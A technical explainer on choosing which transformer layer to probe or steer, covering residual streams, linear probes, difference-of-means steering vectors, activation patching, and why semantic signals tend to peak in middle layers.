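# Choosing which layer of a transformer to intervene on, and the risk of choosing it from probe results

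## What does it mean to choose a layer for an intervention?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, processes text through a series of layers. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32. Each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record these numbers or change them while the model is running. The right change can make the model's answers more truthful or more negative in tone without retraining. A researcher has to choose the layer at which to make the change, because an edit that transforms the answers when made at one layer may do nothing when made at another.

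### Layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step as

h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and block_l stands for the computation in layer l. That computation has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token by itself. The running vector h_l is the residual stream. After layer l it holds the starting vector plus the sum of everything that layers 1 to l have added. At the end the model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and so a prediction of the next one.

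This arithmetic explains why the place of an edit matters. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after layer l. The stream carries v to the output, but every later layer also computes from the altered stream, so the total change at the end is v plus the changes in what those layers add. If l is the last layer, the total change is just v. An edit at an early layer passes through nearly the whole network, which may amplify, transform or cancel it.

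Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare layers across models by normalised depth, a layer's number divided by the number of the last layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked at layer 14 of 32 in one model and layer 21 of 48 in another, and give the depth as about 0.44 in both. Some researchers count layers from 0 and others from 1, and some divide by the total number of layers instead, so the depth given for the same layer can differ by a few hundredths between papers.

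### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations to predict a label, leaving the model unchanged. To probe for sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, Sadeghi and Becker ran 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, through three models and recorded the activation h_l at each review's last token. Their probe is a direction w, and a review's score is the inner product w · h_l, which should be high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. They tested the probe on reviews they had not used to compute w.

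They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive review above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best probes in their family reached 0.96 to 0.98 for both sentiment and truthfulness. Measuring AUROC at every layer and plotting the scores gives a depth profile, and the layer where it peaks is the read-best layer.

### Changing a concept with an edit

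The commonest edit adds a direction to the stream. To find one, a researcher averages the activations at layer l over texts that have the concept, does the same over texts that lack it, and subtracts:

v_l = mean(h_l, with the concept) − mean(h_l, without it)

This is the difference of means, and it serves as a steering vector. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h_l with

h_l + α * v_l

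where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, use this form for steering at one fixed layer. The steering effect is the change in some stated measure of behaviour between steered and unsteered runs.

A second kind of edit removes a direction. If u is a unit vector along the concept's direction, the researcher replaces h_l with h_l − (h_l · u)u, which deletes the stream's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Activation patching instead swaps in activations from another run. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) paired prompts such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", then inserted activations from one prompt's run into the other's. They also patched along a single direction to replace only the sentiment component. Patched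 values at least come from a real text, whereas a large α can push the stream into a state that no text would produce.

An intervention has other settings besides the layer, including the token position. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studies a model's decision whether to call a tool, trains separate probes at nine token positions and adds its vector at one of them. Other methods edit every position after the prompt. Position can matter a good deal, since Tigges and colleagues found that models collect information about sentiment at commas and other tokens with no emotional content of their own.

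Strength is hard to hold constant across layers because the residual stream generally grows longer with depth, so the same added vector may be a much larger relative change at layer 5 than at layer 25. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, therefore scale each push to the current length of h_l. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, set α = 1 to the push that moves the average text without the behaviour exactly onto the average text with it. Sadeghi and Becker compare edits at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. These conventions may rank the layers differently, so a steer-best layer, the one where a single-layer edit has the largest effect, is only defined once the kind of edit and its strength are given.

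### Two recipes for picking the site

One common recipe ranks sites by how well a probe reads them and intervenes at the top of the list. Its historical example is Inference-Time Intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, built to make the LLaMA-7B model more truthful. They ranked attention heads, not whole layers. (Attention in each layer consists of many heads working in parallel, and each adds its own contribution to the stream.)

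They converted TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. For every head, they recorded the activation at the last token of each pair, trained a probe on four fifths of the development data and tested it on the rest. Probes on most heads in a layer did little better than chance, but the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. They then took the top K heads and shifted each head's activation along its truthful direction by α standard deviations at every generated token. After sweeping both settings, they chose K = 48 and α = 15.

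However, Li and colleagues used probe accuracy only to choose where to intervene. To choose the direction, they compared the probe's weights with the difference of means, each at its best strength. On a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative, the unedited model got 30.5%, the probe weights 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. They also tested the ranking of heads by probe accuracy in a limited way. Editing all heads gave 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected ones. This supports editing only some heads, but leaves open whether an equally small set chosen by the measured effect of editing them would have done better.

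Researchers still use probe results to choose whole layers for interventions. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports steering at layer 9 because probes for all its domains performed close to their best there. However, the steering changed the model's behaviour only when the edit covered a range of layers rather than a single one.

The other method skips the probe and tries the intervention itself at each layer. The best-known version comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which other papers often cite as Rimsky et al. (2024). They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. Each question appeared twice, once ending in the letter of each answer. At every layer, they computed a steering vector by taking the mean activation at the letter for answers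 showing the behaviour and subtracting the mean for the opposite answers.

They then added the vector at one layer at a time, at all token positions after the prompt, with multipliers of −1 and +1, and measured how far the model's answers moved on 50 questions that had not been used to build the vector. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect peaked at layer 13 and its neighbours, a normalised depth of roughly 0.4, for all seven behaviours. They tried a range of multipliers only after fixing the layer. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this order is a weakness, because a sweep with one constant multiplier may favour layers that happen to suit that strength.

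Gadgil and colleagues use a more careful version of the sweep for their fixed-layer baseline. They steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line to the model's preference for the target answer, and pick the layer with the steepest average slope. This favours layers where the behaviour changes steadily with strength, and avoids basing the choice on a single strength.

Probe ranking persists partly because it takes less compute than a sweep. A single pass over the labelled texts yields the activations of all layers, and linear probes train quickly. A sweep has to rerun the model for each layer and each strength, so testing 32 layers at two strengths takes 64 passes over the test questions for one behaviour. Some researchers use neither method. Billa describes steering at the middle layer as the standard heuristic and trial and error as the general practice, and Sadeghi and Becker fixed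 their depth in advance.

### Three claims about sentiment at a layer

The two recipes rest on different claims, which the word "represents" tends to blur. Someone who says that a model represents sentiment at layer 12 may mean that a probe can decode sentiment there, that an edit there changes the sentiment of the output, or that the model uses sentiment there when it runs without edits.

Decoding needs the least evidence, since a probe only has to beat chance on texts outside its training set. But a good score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer encodes. Stanford NLP's 2019 blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* proposes a control task in which every word gets a random label. No model can have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control,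 which the post calls selectivity, is therefore a better guide than raw accuracy. In its experiments, linear probes were considerably more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

Testing on a new kind of text also helps. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions in GPT-2 small from a few dozen adjectives in made-up film reviews, then used them to sort tokens in ordinary web text into positive and negative. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 89%, depending on how they found the direction. The test was fairly easy because it covered only tokens at the extreme ends of the direction. Even when a decoding score is high, later layers may not use the signal.

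The evidence that an edit works is a comparison of steered and unsteered output on new prompts, with a random direction of the same size as a control and a check that the text is still coherent. Tigges and colleagues began with a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer. The completions became steadily more hostile and stayed coherent. Sadeghi and Becker measured the same kind of change as a shift in the odds of positive against negative words. Such results show that the edit controls the output, but not how the unedited model arrives at its tone.

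Ordinary use of a direction is the hardest to show, because the evidence has to come from interfering with what the model already does. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, classified correctly, and removed the sentiment direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the model relies on the direction, but poor evidence about any one layer, because the edit changed every layer at once.

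The evidence for single-layer interventions is weaker. When Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment component in one layer of Pythia-1.4b, the predicted sentiment flipped in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. But the 53.5% is for the best layer they found, using a direction they had trained to make such swaps work. Using a plain difference of means as the direction flipped the sentiment in 17.4% of cases.

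The phrase "uses sentiment at layer 12" is also ambiguous. Layer 12 may compute with sentiment, or sentiment may only pass through it to a later layer, and no edit to the stream at a single layer can show which. If layer 5 writes sentiment into the stream and layer 20 reads it, deleting it at layer 12 would damage the output even though layer 12 does nothing with it. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to trace which components write and read the signal. Tigges and colleagues did some of this in GPT-2 small, where two heads in layer 7 copy sentiment onto the word "movie" and later heads read it from there.

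### Two ways to choose badly

Ranking layers by probe accuracy selects the layer where a concept can be decoded best, but the researcher usually wants a layer where an edit works, and sometimes wants to conclude that the model uses the concept there. If the layers rank differently for these purposes, probe accuracy is the wrong criterion. Wang and colleagues report that the rankings differ in three models that handle text, sound and images. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) finds that the rankings agree in some settings of speech models and not in others. More data would not solve the problem, because even a perfect measurement of probe accuracy would only show how well the concept can be decoded.

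The other mistake is to choose a layer and report its effect using the same examples. The highest-scoring layer probably owes part of its score to luck, which inflates the reported effect. This can happen with an effect sweep as easily as with a probe ranking. Panickssery and colleagues used the right criterion but chose their layer on the held-out test questions. Li and colleagues ranked their heads by a proxy, though they kept the questions used for ranking separate from those in the test.

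## Why do semantic signals often peak in the middle layers?

Probe accuracy for concepts such as sentiment or topic tends to rise over a model's early layers, peak around the middle and drop slightly before the output. The drop is surprising at first, because we might expect concepts to be easiest to read from the last layer, after all of the model's computation. What a high score at a layer means depends on which of the competing explanations is right.

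### How much better are the middle layers?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several kinds of language model. They used each layer's activations as an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, and scored the embeddings on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten are classification tasks, such as identifying the emotion in a message. The rest include grouping papers by subject, finding duplicate questions and rating how close two sentences are in meaning.

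Two of the model families, Pythia and Llama 3, are autoregressive transformers, which learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. BERT learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Mamba carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

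Most users should expect something nearer the bottom of that range. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), found that the average score rose from 49.8% at the last layer to 53.3% at the best layer in Pythia-410M, and from 46.9% to 50.9% in Mamba-130M. In LLM2Vec, an 8-billion-parameter transformer adapted to produce embeddings, it rose from 64.7% to 66.8%. Part of each gap may be luck, because the best layer was picked as the highest scorer among many. The last layer is slightly worse for reading meaning in these models, but still useful.

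### The entropy valley

To describe what changes with depth, Skean and colleagues use matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly the token vectors of a prompt spread over different directions. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of tokens. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of K and tr(K) is their sum, the entropy of order α is

S_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) * log( Σ_i (λ_i / tr(K))^α )

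(This α has nothing to do with steering strength.) Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, where the formula becomes the familiar Shannon entropy:

S_1(Z) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, with p_i = λ_i / tr(K)

Each p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction. For a prompt of two tokens whose vectors both have length 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The entropy is 0 if the vectors are identical.

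On Wikipedia text, Pythia's entropy dips sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern called a compression valley. BERT's entropy stays high at every depth, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. The valley deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models discard incidental detail in the middle of the network and keep what matters, which would make the middle layers good embeddings. But BERT and Mamba have little or no valley and also produce their best embeddings before the last layer, so the advantage must have at least one other cause.

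### From tokens to a prediction

In the most common explanation, early layers carry features of individual tokens, attention gathers context, middle layers hold features that different wordings share, and late layers turn those features into a prediction of the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose a similar sequence of four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, but they call their evidence tentative and warn that the stages overlap.

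The evidence that early layers carry token-level features comes mainly from probes. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, trained probes to recover a sentence's length and to detect particular words in it. Both kinds of probe did well in the first few layers and much worse by the middle. Lad and colleagues ran a causal test on GPT-2 and Pythia models, in which they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, whereas deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. This shows that later layers depend heavily on the first one, but it doesn't show which of its features they use.

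Context gathering has the most direct support. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching and found that Llama2-7B reassembles multi-token English words at layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier tokens to the last one, sometimes through the tokens in between, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last token's own vector. The heads in GPT-2 small that copy sentiment onto the word "movie" do something similar for a whole phrase. Lad and colleagues also found that early layers direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, which is consistent with the model assembling words and names first.

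The evidence for features shared across wordings is less direct. Skean and colleagues' benchmark includes nine sentence-similarity tasks, which an embedding can do well on only if sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Zada and colleagues that compared the representations of different languages inside multilingual models. The correlation between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined. Both results suggest that middle and later-middle layers contain shared features, but they don't show that the rest of the model uses them.

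For the final step, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activations to see which tokens they would make most likely. The resulting predictions hardly moved towards the model's final prediction until after about the halfway point, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens also appear. The logit lens reads the activations directly, but it assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, so poor early predictions may partly reflect a difference in coordinates.

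### Depth adds no information about the input

It is tempting to read a rising depth profile as the model learning more about the text from layer to layer. That cannot be right for the text as a whole. Let x be the input, and let H_l be the vectors at all token positions after layer l. In an ordinary run, H_l is a fixed function of x, and H_(l+1) is a fixed function of H_l. Anything that an observer could infer from H_(l+1) could therefore be inferred from H_l, by computing the next layer first. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. For any label y, such as the sentiment of the text,

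I(y; x) ≥ I(y; H_1) ≥ I(y; H_2) ≥ … ≥ I(y; H_L)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and L is the last layer. Each layer can preserve information about the input or lose it, but cannot add any. A classifier with unlimited power and data would do at least as well on the first layer as on the sixteenth.

A linear probe is far from unlimited, since it can only divide the activations with a flat boundary. Suppose that an early layer has one coordinate a for the tone of an adjective (+1 for "good", −1 for "bad") and another coordinate b for negation (+1 without "not", −1 with it). The four phrases then sit at the corners of a square:

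| Phrase | a | b | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | positive |
| not good | +1 | −1 | negative |
| bad | −1 | +1 | negative |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | positive |

The positive phrases occupy opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the negative ones, and a linear probe can't classify all of them correctly. Suppose the next layer writes the product ab into a third coordinate. This coordinate is +1 for both positive phrases and −1 for both negative ones, so a linear probe can classify every phrase correctly from it alone. The new coordinate adds no information beyond a and b, but it puts the sentiment in a form that a linear probe and later layers can use.

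The same reasoning applies to the entropy valley. Low matrix-based entropy need not mean that information has been lost, although both are called compression. In the earlier example of a prompt of two tokens with perpendicular vectors, suppose one vector has length 10 and the other length 1. The eigenvalues are then 100 and 1, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06. The shorter vector is still fully present, and rescaling would restore the original picture. Skean and colleagues do prove that the information a representation carries about its input cannot exceed the representation's entropy, but their theorem concerns standard entropy, which they describe only as analogous to their eigenvalue measure.

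The inequality covers all positions taken together, whereas a probe usually reads one position, often the last token. The information at a single position can increase with depth, because attention brings in content from earlier tokens. The vector at position t after layer l+1 depends on the vectors at positions 1 to t after layer l. If every review in a dataset ends in a full stop, that full stop has the same vector before the first layer in all reviews of a given length, so a probe on it cannot learn anything about sentiment. Once attention has copied something from "superb" or "tedious" to that position, a probe may detect sentiment there. In an autoregressive model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can gather content from the whole text, which is why Cheng and colleagues chose it for their measurements.

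Later layers may also overwrite the sentiment stored at the full stop while computing the next-word prediction, even if the sentiment remains at other positions. A peak in a depth profile therefore marks the layer where a concept is easiest for that kind of probe to extract at the positions it reads, not the layer where the model computes the answer. A fall after the peak does not prove that the information is gone.

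### Intrinsic dimension, and a plateau instead of a peak

Other researchers look for the semantic layers in the geometry of the activations. The models that Cheng and colleagues studied represent each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension of these vectors is only in the tens. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally.

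One estimator of intrinsic dimension uses only each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r_1, and its second nearest, r_2. If the points have an even density locally and intrinsic dimension d, the chance that r_2 / r_1 exceeds some value m is m^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting d to the observed ratios at each layer shows how intrinsic dimension changes with depth.

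Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied this estimator to transformers for proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch. To find the semantic layers, they measured what share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its evolutionary superfamily, excluding close relatives. This share reached about 0.8 in the low-dimensional stretch and fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. In the image models, the match between neighbours' object categories peaked about 40% of the way through the network, where the dimension was also low. A preliminary test of sentence sentiment in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed the same pattern, with the match peaking at the first dip after the early rise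 in dimension.

Cheng and colleagues came to a different conclusion for language. They tested five 32-layer models on 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and web text. The dimension peaked between roughly layers 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words and was absent from untrained models, so it seems to depend on learned processing of language. Probes for word order and sentence coherence reached or came close to their best accuracy in these high-dimensional layers, not in the dip that follows.

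Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. Cheng and colleagues think this difference accounts for part of the disagreement. The choice of measure could also determine whether a peak appears at all. Nearest neighbours share a label only if the concept dominates the distances between vectors, but a trained linear probe needs only one reliable direction and can ignore everything else. If later layers add large components unrelated to the concept, the neighbours will change, but the probe may do as well as before.

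The results fit this reading. Valeriani and colleagues' neighbour scores fall near the output. Cheng and colleagues' linear classifiers for sentiment in film reviews and for toxic comments level off during the high-dimensional phase and stay high in all later layers. When scores are this flat, small random differences can determine which layer appears best to read from. Skean and colleagues' benchmark mixes both kinds of measure, since clustering and sentence similarity depend on distances and classification depends on a trained boundary.

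The rise in dimension that Cheng and colleagues report and the dip in entropy that Skean and colleagues report can occur at the same depth because the two measures compare different tokens. Intrinsic dimension here is computed across the last tokens of many prompts, while entropy is computed across the tokens within one prompt. The tokens of each prompt may cluster around a single direction while different prompts spread out along many.

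Most of these profiles come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Semantic signals of this kind therefore also occur outside small research models, but their presence does not show that they peak at the same relative depth.

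### Three explanations for the decline

The steps from tokens to features explain why scores rise. Why they fall again in some measurements is more disputed.

One explanation is that late layers specialise in the training objective. The last vector has to produce scores for the next token, and much of a text's meaning has no bearing on its next word. Cheng and colleagues found that probes for the words in a sentence lose accuracy in the middle layers and recover towards the end, probably because the model is preparing to output a word. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) tracked the dominant directions of the activations through 31 models and located the sharpest turn in each. The turn came at an average normalised depth of 0.56 in embedding models built on encoders such as BERT, 0.89 in those built on autoregressive models, and 0.78 in six ordinary language models.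 Specialisation would produce a late turn, although the dominant directions may not be the ones that carry meaning.

Skean and colleagues argue more specifically that autoregressive training causes the middle-layer peak. They probed five image models for object categories. In AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and entropy dipped there too. In the other four, which learn by other methods, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. However, the models differ in other ways, and the protein models studied by Valeriani and colleagues are a counterexample. They learn to fill in masked amino acids, not to predict the next one, yet their semantic scores still halve near the output. Training on masked inputs doesn't always cause a decline either, since BEiT, one of the four image models whose accuracy kept rising, learns by reconstructing masked patches.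 Specialisation is a good explanation of the decline where it occurs, but the type of training does not reliably predict whether it will occur.

According to the compression account, middle layers are better because they have stripped out irrelevant detail. In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that their measures of the activations were strongly associated with benchmark scores across layers. In an earlier study, they also reported a correlation of −0.43 between middle-layer entropy in Llama3-8B and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but it answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%. It therefore had hardly any above-chance performance that could correlate with entropy.

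These are correlations, and whether low or high entropy counts as favourable varies. Skean and colleagues credit low entropy with producing good embeddings, but when they compare Qwen 2.5 with a version trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, they credit the second model's higher entropy with preserving context. Both could be true for different tasks, but if either low or high entropy can be good, measuring it does little to identify the best layer in advance.

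The third account starts from the length, or norm, of the vectors. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the vector of the first token, usually a marker that opens the text, suddenly becomes enormous in the early layers. Its norm grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens, and a their average alignment with it, from 0 to 1. They prove that the share of the largest direction, p_1 in the entropy formula, satisfies

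p_1 ≥ (M/R + a) / (M/R + 1)

If M is 100 times R, one direction holds at least 99% of the total even when a is 0, so the entropy must be low. The two-token example with lengths 10 and 1 is the smallest such case.

They also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the opening token in LLaMA3-8B, leaving everything else in place. The token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Most heads in the middle layers normally direct much of their attention to the opening token, a pattern known as an attention sink, but these sinks disappeared after the removal.

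This is the best causal evidence in the debate, but it explains the valley and not necessarily the semantic peak. If one token with no meaning of its own creates most of the valley, the valley is little evidence of how the model treats the meaningful words. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that attention links the two, because heads that attend to the sink bring in little from other tokens, leaving the network to refine what it has already gathered. They place this phase between 20% and 85% of depth, a range so wide that a semantic peak inside it only weakly supports the theory.

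*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the enormous activations appear abruptly in one layer. After that layer, their direction stays stable and the representations become less diverse. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress the enormous ones while the attention sinks remain, so the sinks do not require enormous activations in every design.

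Specialisation is the best-supported explanation for the decline in semantic signals after the middle layers, and norm growth is the best-supported explanation for the valley in the entropy curve. The idea that compression causes good embeddings has the weakest support, because much of the valley reflects a single token. The lowest point of the entropy curve is therefore not a reliable way to locate a semantic layer.

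### Brain recordings

Evidence from neuroscience also favours the middle layers. Researchers usually give the same text to a person in a brain scanner and to a language model, then fit a linear map from one layer's activations to the recorded brain activity. A layer's alignment with the brain is how well its map predicts new recordings. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 such studies from 2023 to 2025, all using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Intermediate layers generally aligned best, as Toneva and Wehbe had found in 2019.

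The location of the peak depends on the model. In one study in the review, by Antonello and colleagues, alignment with the brain peaked in relatively early layers of LLaMA models and then declined slowly, while in OPT models it peaked about three quarters of the way through. The high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues identified also came later in OPT than in Llama 3. Antonello and Cheng found that layers with higher intrinsic dimension align better with the brain, which makes it less likely that the middle-layer advantage is a quirk of particular text benchmarks.

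The exceptions are mostly outside text. Alignment with brain activity declined from early to deep layers in a set of video models, and rose steadily with depth in the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model. López-Cardona and colleagues advise treating the effect of depth as a qualitative pattern, because the studies use different recordings, brain regions and scores. A linear map to brain activity is also a kind of linear probe, so a high score doesn't show whether the model uses the features at that layer.

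## When is a depth profile misleading?

The middle-layer pattern is an average over many tasks and models, and a single depth profile can peak almost anywhere. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and recorded its activations just before each answer. A probe for whether the question concerned events after the model's training data ended scored highest at layer 13. A probe for whether the answer would be correct peaked at layer 18, and one that separated refusals from wrong answers peaked at layer 28, the last. All the activations came from the same runs, so the peaks differ because of the labels and the questions they cover.

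Training also affects the depth profile. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over a series of steps instead of writing one token at a time. Two of them, MDLM and SEDD, use GPT-2's 12-layer architecture. Probe accuracy on sentiment rose in MDLM from 80.9% at layer 0 to about 84% in the upper layers, but in SEDD it fell from 81.5% to 77.8% at layer 4 before recovering. The profile also varied with the attribute being probed. In LLaDA, a 32-layer model, accuracy on sentiment levelled off around layers 20 to 23, while accuracy on topic peaked at layer 28.

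The test data can also change the curve. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probed an image transformer on many classification benchmarks and traced the weakness of its deep layers mainly to differences between the training and test images. A decline in the late layers may therefore reflect the benchmark as much as the network.

### Cues carried by a single word

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how much a depth profile can depend on the examples. The authors wrote 340 pairs of sentences for each of four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. The sentences in a pair differed only in a demographic word, such as "man" or "woman". The authors trained a probe at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base to identify which group a sentence mentioned, using activations averaged over all its tokens. AUROC was close to 1 at every layer.

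They then built mixed datasets of 300 sentences, in which only 30% contained a demographic word. The rest used neutral words such as "person" and had random labels. Even an ideal probe cannot reach an AUROC of 1 on such data. In 49% of the positive-negative pairs that AUROC compares (0.7 × 0.7), both sentences are neutral, so the probe ranks them at chance. If it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49/2, or 0.755.

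On the mixed data, the layers no longer scored alike. The last layer always scored below the best one, by 0.9 to 6.0 points (hundredths of AUROC). In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was layer 1 or 2 rather than a middle layer. The smallest gaps may be noise, since the middle-layer scores of these models varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points when the same data was split differently.

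The paired sentences had shown that the demographic word was readable at every depth, so the mixed data probably measured how easily a probe could find the right direction from 90 informative sentences among 210 with random labels.

Hai and Li attribute the early peaks to the nature of the cue. A token's starting vector identifies the token, so a probe can separate "man" from "woman" before layer 1. When the word alone is enough for the classification, later layers add no useful information, and the probe must pick out the same signal from more variation.

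A concept that depends on several words needs more processing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, compared two datasets about morality in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model with public checkpoints from its training. In the first, one loaded word changes, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probe accuracy averaged about 95% across all layers. In the second, the changed word is mild and its moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Accuracy was lower, and it peaked at layers 8 to 10 in the early checkpoints and at layer 7 in the finished model. A researcher who used only the first dataset might conclude that moral judgement is equally available at every depth.

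### A late signal that depends on the question

The last letter of "cat" is also a property of a single word, but its depth profile is different. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared a prompt to be completed with the letter (The last letter of the word "cat" is) with a neutral sentence (The word "cat" appears in this sentence). They measured how much more accurate a probe was than a predictor given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

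At the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence, the probe beat this baseline in all 16 models. The starting vector alone accounted for 73% of the advantage, so spelling resembles the demographic cues up to this point.

At the last token of the question, however, accuracy rose twice. It rose briefly at about 10% of depth, by a similar amount in every model, perhaps because attention copied the spelling from the neighbouring word. It rose again in the second half of the network, much further in larger models. The accuracy gained by asking the question grew by 0.16 in this half for every tenfold increase in parameters, but showed no detectable growth in the first quarter. About 70% of the gain appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter itself, and asking about another property of the word's spelling added little.

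So no single layer is best for reading a word's last letter. A profile measured at the last token of neutral sentences would miss most of the late signal, and a search over all layers could select the early bump in a small model and the late rise in a large one. Acharya and colleagues do not settle what produces the late signal. The model may compute the letter when asked, combine information from several tokens of the word, or make existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

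### When many layers score alike

Hai and Li's paired sentences also illustrate a ceiling effect. Suppose that a probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres s standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92 and a separation of 4 gives 0.998. Across six models and four attributes, the separations that Hai and Li measured in the middle layers ranged from about 8 to 40, and every AUROC rounded to 1.000. Differences between layers can disappear in the same way. The layer with the nominal maximum then owes its place to a few stray examples.

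Probe accuracy also saturates when the label is the language of a text. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that probes on six multilingual models identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the input embeddings.

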